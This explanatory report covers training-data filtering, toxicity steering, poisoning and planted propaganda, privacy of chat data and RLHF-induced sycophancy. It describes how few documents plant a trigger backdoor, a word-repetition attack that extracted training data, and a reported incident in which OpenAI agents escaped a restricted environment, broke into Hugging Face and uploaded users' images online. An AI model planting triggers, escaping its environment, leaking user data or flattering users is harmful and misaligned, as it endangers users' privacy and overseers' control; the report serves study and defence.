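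The proposed mechanism depends on how a model stores concepts. Researchers can often represent a concept as a direction in the model's activations. A model has more concepts than independent directions, so some of them must overlap. Li and colleagues measure the overlap, which they call entanglement, as

E(i) = the largest value of |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

where v(i) is the direction of concept i, with length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept overlaps with no other, and 1 means that it shares a direction with another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with others. As the researchers added examples of it, the overlap fell.

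This matters for steering, in which software shifts a model's activations away from toxicity as the model writes. If the direction for toxicity has a 0.8 overlap with the direction for informal speech, moving the activations 10 units away from toxicity also moves them 8 units away from informal speech, which the developer wants to keep. With an overlap of 0.3, the side effect is 3 units. If 4chan posts help a model form a more distinct concept of toxicity, steering should have smaller side effects.

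The researchers then compared a model trained only on C4 with one whose training data was 10% 4chan. The toxicity scores below run from 0 to 100 and come from a test with prompts about minority and other demographic groups. A lower loss on ordinary web text means a method preserved more of the model's general ability.

| Method | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
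|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any correction, the 4chan model was more toxic than the C4 model, but with every method in the table it became less toxic. Weak steering did this with almost no harm to the model's predictions. Strong steering nearly eliminated toxic output but raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, which means that the model gave the correct next token, on average, only a little over half the probability it had given before. Post-training with example answers, which isn't in the table, lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score by about 12 points and the C4 model's by about 2, which left the 4chan model only slightly less toxic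 (37.6 against 39.3).

These results don't show that developers should leave extremist text in their corpora. In the steering tests, toxicity was lowest when 4chan posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again above that. That is 200 times the share of extremist and hateful documents in Dolma, so the benefit may not appear at the levels found in ordinary web text. C4 isn't completely clean, since it contains pages from Stormfront. Li and colleagues trained each version only twice and say that developers would have to find the right share for their own models. A model with hundreds of times as many weights and far more training text might form a clear concept of toxicity without any extra 4chan posts.

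The researchers also attacked the models with 200 prompts designed to get past their defences. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. With 200 prompts, that gap could easily be chance.

### Whose writing gets deleted

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters for training data and three guardrails, which are programs that check a chatbot's input and output while people use it. The filters were a list of slurs, the list of sexual words that C4's makers used, Dolma's classifier, and a classifier built from posts in banned Reddit communities. The team ran them on sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned people's gender or region of origin.

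Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual words flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned people who aren't transgender. It flagged 61.4% of mentions of women and 47.3% of mentions of men. The guardrails showed similar gaps. These percentages show which groups the word list affects most. The share of all mentions it removes from the web is lower, because the comparison left out sentences that no filter flagged.

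The word list flagged 99.3% of mentions of Central Americans, while Dolma's classifier flagged 8.1%. A region needed just 50 sentences to be included in the comparison, so a few unusual pages could have raised the 99.3% figure. The slur list flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of others, because it contained few words aimed at them. A developer could therefore avoid some of the harm by choosing a different filter, though the classifiers also make strange mistakes, such as when Dolma's flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts.

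Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided which ones they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. This figure doesn't measure the filters' error rate on ordinary web text, because the team chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also considered what would be lost by removing each sentence. They recommended keeping some escort advertisements, which many developers would readily delete, because removing them would make sex workers less visible.

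A filtered model may also be worse at recognising the language that its developer removed. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* provides the best controlled evidence: removing almost a tenth of The Pile made the model only 1% worse at identifying toxic text. Recognition of extremist slang may suffer more because the slang appears in fewer places. When de Kock and colleagues trained a small classifier further on millions of posts from Stormfront and Incels, its score for judging how radical a text was rose from 56.9 to as much as 62.1 out of 100, even though the test texts were mainly jihadist and far-right. The researchers blame filtering for general models' poor performance on such language, but didn't compare filtered models with unfiltered ones.

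### Filtering Russian propaganda

The Latvian company Tilde has used filters against state propaganda in a working model. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has 30 billion weights and covers 34 European languages, including Russian and Ukrainian. The team first blocked sites linked to propaganda and disinformation, many of which are banned in the EU, but still found anti-Ukrainian and strongly anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text. Waight and colleagues found that site lists would also miss most Chinese state-coordinated text.

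Tilde's team then sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups with a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together. They deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents. This takes few resources and needs no labelled examples of propaganda. But it selects documents by subject, regardless of opinion, so it would also delete a Russian journalist's criticism of the war or a gay Russian's memoir. The team's benchmarks for the base model test grammar, reading comprehension and exam knowledge, so they would not show whether the model gives fewer propagandistic answers, or whether it now knows too little about the war to correct a false claim.

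### Deleting the text or adding context

Developers can also rewrite or label harmful text instead of removing it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used a small Llama model to rewrite harmful passages so that they explained the risks or corrected misleading claims. This produced more than 100 billion tokens of new training text. Another method keeps the original words and adds a label such as "This is a toxic post", so that the developer can later ask the model for non-toxic text. Li and colleagues also tested this method. It cut the toxicity score from 41.4 to 19.0 on their test about demographic groups, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on a second test.

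Labelling and rewriting both depend on a classifier to find harmful documents, so they miss whatever it misses. But they lose less than deletion does when the classifier flags a harmless document. If it wrongly flags 22 news reports for each hateful page, deletion removes all 22, while labelling keeps them in the corpus with an unnecessary warning. Rewriting loses more than labelling but less than deletion, because a rewritten forum post no longer contains the slang that a moderator's model would need to learn.

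Nikolaev and Mattheis point out that removing a page from training data doesn't silence its writer the way deleting a post does, because the page stays on the web, so they doubt that free speech should be the main concern. That is a fair point about individual writers, but a chatbot used by millions may still know less about the groups whose pages a filter tends to delete. Nikolaev and Mattheis also warn that borderline material, written to make extreme ideas sound normal, could still lead to extremist answers after a developer has removed everything explicit.

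Good evidence supports deleting weapons knowledge from training data, and few users need what is removed. For hateful and extremist text, the experiments give more support to keeping some of it, with labels, and using post-training to control what the model writes than to deleting it all. But nobody has shown that this works best in a large commercial model. Developers can also make different choices for different products. de Kock and colleagues suggest using one model to write text and another, trained on extremist material, to help moderators detect such material.

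## Can outsiders plant text that later models will repeat?

Anyone can publish text that may end up in a training corpus. In experiments, a few hundred planted documents were enough to change the behaviour of models with up to 13 billion weights. It is much less clear whether planted propaganda has changed a commercial chatbot. Chatbots sometimes repeat such propaganda, but most can search the web, so they may have found it while answering rather than learned it in training.

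### How much planted text survives

For planted text to change a model's weights, a crawler must fetch the page it is on, software must extract it from the page's code, and it must pass the developer's filters. The model must then learn it well enough for the effect to outlast post-training. Even then, the text affects an answer only if a user's question brings it out. Retrieval skips most of these steps, because a search engine only has to index the page and rank it highly.

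Some planted text is accidentally lost when web pages are collected. In April 2026, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, searched Common Crawl for propaganda. Its *Pravda in the pipeline* describes Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that republish state media on sites that look independent. Many of those sites load their articles with scripts, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the saved pages that DFRLab checked contained no article text.

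Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI measured the losses for comments on web pages in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026. They posted nothing on real sites. Instead, they took 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release, replaced existing comments with planted ones in their own copies, and put the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. They calculated the chance that a planted comment ends up in the corpus as

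P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extracted) × P(page passes filters)

Multiplying the three values, 0.034, 0.719 and 0.055, gives about 0.0013, or one page in 750. The filters removed most pages for reasons other than the planted text, such as not being in English. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often than pages with the planted text, at 7.2% compared with 5.5%.

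The researchers point out that 0.13% of documents is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3 (0.067%). To reach that level, however, someone would have to comment on every page that has a comment section, or about 68 million pages in a Common Crawl release of about 2 billion. In a separate tally, only 23% of the pages with comments let visitors post without an account. Counting only those pages lowers the 0.13% to about 0.03%, before moderators or spam filters remove anything.

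### What the models learned

The same team trained models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion weights on web text that contained planted claims favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a new sentence favouring the planted side than to the same sentence with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%. These are the results for the largest model:

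| Planted share of training tokens | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Even the smallest dose shifted the base model, but post-training on clean example answers removed most of the shift. The remainder didn't grow steadily with the dose, so some of it may be noise. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after post-training, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Tice and colleagues found a more lasting effect from stories about well-behaved AI, but those stories made up 1% of the training tokens, ten times the highest dose here.

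### Why a trigger is easier to plant than a belief

A trigger is a rare phrase that makes a model do something unusual, though the model behaves normally without it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports how few documents it takes to plant one. The team studied 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, using documents meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

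The lowest dose in the Boeing and Airbus experiment was similar in size, roughly 520,000 tokens for the largest model. It moved the model's preference by 11 percentage points, whereas the trigger made a model's output collapse.

The difference probably comes from competition with other text. A rare trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so gibberish follows nearly every example of it in the training data, however much ordinary text the developer adds. A claim about a well-known subject competes with everything else written about it. If 250 planted pages make the claim and 50,000 others contradict it, the planted pages are about 0.5% of the relevant pages. A planted claim also has to affect answers to many differently worded questions, while a trigger needs only one response to one phrase. By the same reasoning, false claims should be easiest to plant on subjects almost nobody else has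 written about.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic post-training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different trigger they planted, which made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic cautions that the result may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports triggers that survived post-training in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights. However, the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, more than 600 times the share in the 13-billion-weight models.

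Triggers are also easier for a developer to remove. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. In the study of comments, planted gibberish survived this rewriting in only 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that copy and translate material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin commentators. It is separate from the Russian news site Pravda.ru. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) gives its history. The network started in April 2022, and Viginum, a French government agency, later traced it to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6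 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit concluded that the network was probably meant to influence AI models, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming". The same evidence would fit an attempt to fill search results, which can also influence chatbots.

DFRLab found that Common Crawl's archive held only 37 articles from the Pravda network's main English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The later figure equals about 0.002% of the pages in a single release, though the articles cover a narrow range of subjects. Pravda's pages can also reach a corpus indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes often cited them.

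*The Digital Poisoners* (Brandizzi) counts nearly 2 million documents from 306 "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone, but that figure is unreliable. The count begins in 2013, nine years before the network existed, and two-thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. *Pravda* is a mainstream Slovak newspaper and *Ukrainska Pravda* is an independent Ukrainian one, so the count probably includes ordinary journalism. The paper classes only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

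A model may not have learned text that is in the archive. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model from Meta, with older propaganda because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. DFRLab gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine, and the model completed it almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, as happens with most text that has few copies.

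DFRLab also writes that the only remedy for planted text in a model's weights is to retrain the model from scratch. There is some reason to doubt this, since further clean training weakened both the triggers and the brand preferences in the experiments.

### When little else has been written

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network. Its staff asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if it were true, and with the aim of producing misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claims in 34% of answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's pages. Ukraine's president never banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, but six of the ten chatbots treated the ban as real when asked why he had imposed it.

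Academic researchers soon questioned the result. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots and found that only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers (8%), all of them responses to the ten prompts about obscure claims, some of which were borrowed from NewsGuard. None of the 96 answers about three widely debunked claims cited the network. The researchers attribute this to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have written little or nothing, so a search turns up whatever exists. Their sample is small, and Microsoft's Copilot gave nearly all the answers that cited Pravda.

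Two tests from late 2026 support the idea that scarcity matters. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) used only questions about claims that mainstream news had not covered. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the claims in about 70% of answers. Claude challenged or qualified 60% of the claims it repeated, compared with 20% for Mistral. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) describes a much larger test, in which five models answered 6,000 questions drawn from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine.

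| Test | Questions | Answers | Repeated or agreed with the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, asked in three ways | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Ten obscure prompts, three on widely debunked claims | 416 | 5% |
| GDI | Claims without mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda themes and ordinary news | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The tests used different models and scoring rules, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but the choice of questions clearly has a large effect on the results. Greene and Shapiro's figure is the best guide for ordinary questions about Ukraine, and it fell further when the questions did not come from propaganda.

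A planted lie can create its own data void. If a propagandist invents the capture of a village, no reliable outlet will have reported it. Reliable text can also become scarce in the training data itself. When independent public broadcasters blocked crawlers in 2024, the number of their pages in English web crawls fell several-fold, according to Li and colleagues.

None of these percentages shows how much came from training rather than web search. Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix that every chatbot in the academic audit had web search and controlled when to use it. A link to a Pravda page suggests that the chatbot found the material by searching. An answer without a link could come from training or search, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched without giving citations.

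### Defences

A company can block known propaganda sites from both its search tool and its training data. GDI tried this for search with a list of 191 sites. Without the list, those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers, and with it, for only one. Yet how often Claude agreed with the claims did not clearly change. The same claims may have reached it through other sites. The Pravda network keeps adding domains, and its articles are copies, so blocking it leaves the originals available. *SWARM* (Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) found that a blocklist missed most pages supporting Russian propaganda in search results, because mainstream sites carried such material too. Language models that classified pages by their text did better, but the best scored only 0.73 on a measure where 1 means finding every such page with no false alarms.

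Bergmanis and colleagues, who built the TildeOpen model, filtered Russian text more strictly than text in other languages. Russians can go to prison for up to 15 years for opposing the war, so what remains online is one-sided. The team acknowledges that the filter may have removed forums where Russians discuss everyday life and that the model may still repeat propaganda.

Developers could remove comments during text extraction, or compare saved copies of a page and check anything newly added. Website owners could require an account to comment. Anthropic argues that defenders have some advantage, because an attacker must choose the planted text first and the developer can then inspect the data and the trained model.

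### How to tell whether the weights changed

In a convincing test, researchers would switch off search and memory and ask the model about two sets of similar claims from the planted sites. The first set would be claims that had appeared only on those sites when the model's training data ended, and the second would be claims the sites published later. The model can't have learned the later claims in training, so the rate at which it agreed with them would show how often it accepts a plausible falsehood or follows a leading question. If it agreed with the earlier claims much more often, and an older version of the model did not, planted text would be a likely cause.

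Evidence that a model learned a claim from planted pages is stronger if the model also repeats details found only on those pages, such as an invented name or an odd mistranslation. Without such details, the model might have learned the claim from RT or from a news article debunking it. The developer could test this further by searching its training corpus for the pages and training two models that differ only in whether their data includes them.

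## How does a conversation become training data, and can it reach other people?

A provider stores conversations, checks whether each account's plan and settings allow training, removes identifying details, and selects some of the remaining conversations for training or testing. Large models rarely memorise something that one person typed once. Private chats that have reached strangers have usually come from a stored copy or a public web page, not from a model's weights.

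### From the chat window to the training data

Suppose a tenant uses a free ChatGPT or Gemini account to write a letter to her landlord. She types her name, her address and her son's asthma diagnosis, and uploads a photo of the mould in his bedroom. Neither Google nor OpenAI fully explains what can happen to this information next. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* describes much of what can happen at Google. For ChatGPT, the main sources are OpenAI's page on how it uses data and a diagram of its privacy safeguards (OpenAI, 2025).

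| Step | What the companies document | What outsiders have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Google saves chats for 18 months by default; OpenAI says it retains "certain data" | Whether the training teams work from separate copies |
| Check of plan and settings | Both companies leave out chats from users who have switched training off, with some exceptions at Google | At what point the software makes this check |
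| De-identification | Both separate chats from accounts, and OpenAI also filters out identifying details | How many details slip through in real chats |
| Sampling | Google says people review "a subset" of chats | How large the subset is and how Google picks it |
| Review or scoring | Google's reviewers rate replies and suggest better ones; OpenAI uses feedback from staff and users | How much of the scoring software does |
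| Use | Both train models on chats, and Google also mentions safety classifiers | What any particular chat is used for |

Neither company could have people read every chat, so software probably does most of the selecting. It might drop greetings and near-duplicates and keep chats where the user corrected the model, but that is a guess based on what would be useful for training.

### What Privacy Filter removes

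OpenAI first separates a conversation from the user's account. It then looks for personal details in the text with a version of Privacy Filter, a small model it released in April 2026 for anyone to download. The tenant's name and address are in the letter itself, so separating the conversation from her account would not remove them.

Privacy Filter labels every token in a passage as ordinary text or as one of eight kinds of personal detail, using the words on both sides. The labels also mark where a detail begins and ends, so there are 33 of them (four positions for each of the eight kinds, plus one for ordinary text). The software then chooses the most probable valid sequence of labels, which makes it less likely to mask only half of a phone number, and replaces each detail with a tag such as PRIVATE_PHONE. In OpenAI's sample email, it masks both people's names, an email address, a phone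 number, a file number and a date, but the masked email still shows that a company is planning a product launch.

The filter caught 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal details in a standard benchmark of synthetic text. OpenAI (2026) also reports harder tests in the model card, including one that used short English examples in which the detail either followed a clue, such as "This is my home landline number", or appeared alone.

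| Kind of detail | Caught after a clue | Caught without a clue |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 96.2% |
| Person's name | 99.4% | 88.5% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 22.0% |
| Password or access key | 70.8% | 36.1% |
| Postal address | 41.4% | 21.4% |

People usually put their address at the top of a letter without any context to identify it, so the filter could easily miss the tenant's. In a separate test of 13 other languages, the share of personal details it caught ranged from 80% in Hausa to 93% in Portuguese. It missed about 20% of those in synthetic medical and legal questions, partly because the questions contained unusual account numbers. Further training on similar questions raised the share it caught to 96%. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version internally, which may do better on real chats than the public one.

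Even a good filter lets through many personal details when a company processes so many conversations. If the eligible chats contained 10 million of them and the filter caught 98%, 200,000 would remain. Masking also leaves most of the story intact. If the tenant wrote that she lived above the only bakery in her village, neighbours could recognise her without her name. OpenAI writes that Privacy Filter is "not an anonymization tool".

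### Who reads the chats

At Google, trained reviewers, some working for outside contractors, read a subset of chats. They judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer might read the tenant's letter and tone down a paragraph that would antagonise her landlord.

Google disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to contractors. This doesn't remove a name the user typed into the chat. Google warns people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals.

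After a user switches off the setting that allows training, Google's reviewers may still read chats for safety reasons. If the user sends feedback on a reply, Google can also collect the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and use them to develop its models.

In OpenAI's diagram, post-training feedback comes from paid AI trainers, red-teamers (testers who try to make a model misbehave), employees, and users whose settings allow it. The diagram does not list user chats as a source for pretraining, so they may matter mainly in post-training.

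### What a chat can be used for

The tenant's conversation could serve several purposes:

- **Example answer:** Developers pair her request with an approved reply, which the model learns to imitate.
- **Preference pair:** They keep two replies to her request and record which one a person or another model preferred.
- **Reinforcement learning task:** The model answers her request many times, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more probable.
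- **Safety classifier:** Her messages become an example for a small model that separates harmless requests from dangerous ones.
- **Test set:** Developers keep her request out of training and use it to compare versions of the model.

Google documents the first of these uses when it describes reviewers' suggested replies, and it also mentions updating safety classifiers. OpenAI documents learning from human feedback, which usually involves preference pairs. The companies don't say how they divide conversations among the five uses.

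According to its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 1,400 customer prompts for example answers, 27,000 for comparing replies and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. It took no more than 200 prompts from any one customer and filtered personal details out of the prompts it trained on. Current models need far more data, and the proportions may have changed.

How a developer uses the conversation affects how likely the tenant's own words are to end up in the model's weights. When the conversation serves as an example answer, developers usually calculate the loss only on the reply, so the model isn't trained to predict her message. But a reply that redrafts her letter repeats much of what she wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from replies it has written, and these may repeat her details too. A safety classifier outputs only a label or a score,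 so it can't reproduce her letter.

### Shared links and public collections

A provider's training setting has no effect on a chat the user has made public. Chatbots let users share a conversation by creating a link to it. If a search engine finds the link, strangers can find the chat, and other companies' crawlers may collect it like any other web page.

In July 2025 the magazine *Fast Company* found about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations in Google's search results. The users had ticked a box that made their chats discoverable, though some probably didn't realise what that meant. OpenAI withdrew the option and asked search engines to remove the pages. Weeks later, *Forbes* reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, though those users had only pressed a share button. Removing a page from search results does not delete copies that others have saved.

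Researchers also publish collections of chats. The best known is WildChat, which contains about a million conversations that people had with OpenAI's models in 2023 and 2024. Its creators ran a website that gave free access to the models to anyone who agreed to let them collect and publish the conversations. They tried to remove personal details, but Mireshghallah and colleagues later found many left, often in text that people had asked the chatbot to translate. Someone who pastes in a colleague's email for translation can make it public without the colleague's consent.

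WildChat's website used OpenAI's models through the API, and OpenAI doesn't train on API data by default. But other developers did train on the conversations, including the Allen Institute, which used about 100,000 of them to post-train its Tülu 3 models. Changing a setting at OpenAI can't remove a conversation from WildChat or from models trained on it.

### Lee Luda

The clearest case of a chatbot passing private messages to strangers comes from South Korea. In December 2020 the start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. About 750,000 people talked to it in less than three weeks. Some noticed that its replies contained what looked like real people's names and addresses. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021, after complaints about these replies and its hostile remarks on minorities.

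Scatter Lab also ran an app called Science of Love. Users uploaded their chats with a partner on KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging service, and the app estimated how much affection the partner felt. South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company had used about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users to develop Lee Luda without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. The app's terms said the company might use the data to develop new services, but the regulator did not accept this as valid consent to use it for a chatbot. The partners hadn't agreed to the terms at all. In April 2021 the regulator fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won, then about $93,000.

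Unlike today's chatbots, Lee Luda took its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences that women in their twenties had written. A model that Scatter Lab had trained on the messages chose a sentence that suited the conversation, and the chatbot sent it word for word. A sentence that one woman had written only once could therefore reach a stranger even if the model hadn't memorised it.

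### Can a large model repeat one person's chat?

No case as clear as Lee Luda is publicly known for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced passages of training text, including real people's contact details. The researchers recognised these passages because they matched public web pages. They could not search OpenAI's stored conversations, so they would not have recognised a sentence from somebody's chat. The absence of a confirmed case is therefore only weak evidence that these chatbots don't repeat users' conversations.

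Better evidence comes from the *Hubble* experiment, in which models needed many copies of a passage before they could write it out. A single chat provides far fewer copies, and its effect on the model's weights may be too small to matter. For example, a ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values. If one mention made the right number a thousand times more probable than an average guess, the model would still produce it only about once in 10 million attempts.

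Post-training carries more risk than those figures suggest, because developers may train on a small set of examples several times. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on its example answers 16 times. Post-training also comes last, and models tend to retain the most from text used late in training. The risk also rises if many people paste in the same text, such as a memo sent to a whole company. OpenAI says it post-trains its models not to repeat training data, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

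A reply containing a stranger's name and address can have causes other than training on user conversations. The model may have invented plausible details that happen to belong to someone, or found them on the web. Software faults can also expose chats. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The model had not learned from those chats, and OpenAI fixed the bug without retraining the model.

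### Fifty-three images

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software and websites, had posted ChatGPT users' images online. According to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode*, the agents sent data from OpenAI's internal training and testing systems to outside sites. In 53 instances, they uploaded users' images to image-hosting services. The links were not publicly listed, but anyone who had one could presumably open it.

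OpenAI found these cases while reviewing its agents' behaviour. The review began after the company disclosed in July that agents had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that the break-in was part of a wider pattern in which models used unacceptable methods to complete difficult tasks. This pattern might also explain the images, since an agent might upload a picture to get a web address that some online tools, such as image searches, can use. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

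In *OpenAI says its rogue agents posted 53 ChatGPT users’ images online*, Constantin (2026) quotes the company as saying, "This is not an appropriate use of this data." OpenAI said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face break-in. Hosting providers have removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to get the rest taken down in late September.

OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether the images showed real people, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether the 53 cases meant 53 images or 53 users, who might each have uploaded several.

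All the images came from users whose chats were eligible for training. OpenAI trains on chats from personal plans unless the user opts out, so some of these users may never have made a choice, though The Brussels Times describes them as having agreed. Data from business plans and the API would have been included only if an administrator had opted in.

OpenAI says it had de-identified the material, but three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that some personal details may remain. Images are a particular problem because the public version of Privacy Filter works only on text, so it couldn't blur a face or the address on a photographed letter. Constantin also reports that OpenAI cannot link the images to user accounts. This protects users' identities inside the company, but presumably also prevents OpenAI from telling them that their images were leaked.

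OpenAI had kept these images in systems that its agents could reach, and the agents copied them to the web, so nobody had to extract them from a model's weights. OpenAI could have prevented this by keeping user files out of the agents' reach or by blocking uploads to outside sites. Removing duplicates from training data or teaching a model to refuse requests for private information would not have stopped the agents from copying the files. The company expects its review to take months, so it may find more cases.

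## How does learning from users change the next version?

When the tenant gives a chatbot's draft of her letter a thumbs-up, her rating, together with many others, can change how later versions answer everyone, including people who never rate anything. Many of the changes are improvements, such as following instructions more closely. But people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter. OpenAI released an update with this fault in April 2025 and withdrew it within days.

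### From a rating to a change in behaviour

Developers usually use ratings to train a reward model first. This is a second model that reads a conversation and a reply and gives the reply a score, the reward, which estimates how much people would like it. It learns from preference pairs, which record which of two replies a person preferred. The standard way to turn scores into predictions is the Bradley-Terry formula:

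P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two replies. Suppose the reward model gives one draft of the tenant's letter 2 points and another draft 1 point. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first draft 73% of the time. If the tenant prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and the training software adjusts the reward model's weights to bring the two scores closer together.

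A thumbs-up concerns only one reply, so it doesn't create a preference pair. Developers can instead train a model to predict thumbs-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Some models predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and others predicted whether the user would continue the chat within ten minutes.

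The developer then trains the chatbot to write replies that earn a higher reward. A penalty keeps it from moving too far from the model it started as. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training, in which

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

and β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.41. With β = 1, the model will agree 27% of the time after training. With β = 4, it will agree 56% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become the model's usual behaviour.

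### Why approval can reward flattery

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or praise users against the evidence. To find out how often reward models encourage it, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average.

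They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen one agreed with the user more often on those questions, while corrections became more common on the others. Training on ratings can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on which kind of reply earns the higher reward.

Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as with thumbs-ups, but they did not test this.

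*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker preference for agreement than the simple account suggests. The team, based at Meta, used a language model to judge how strongly each reply in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one.

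| Collection | Who chose | All comparisons | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
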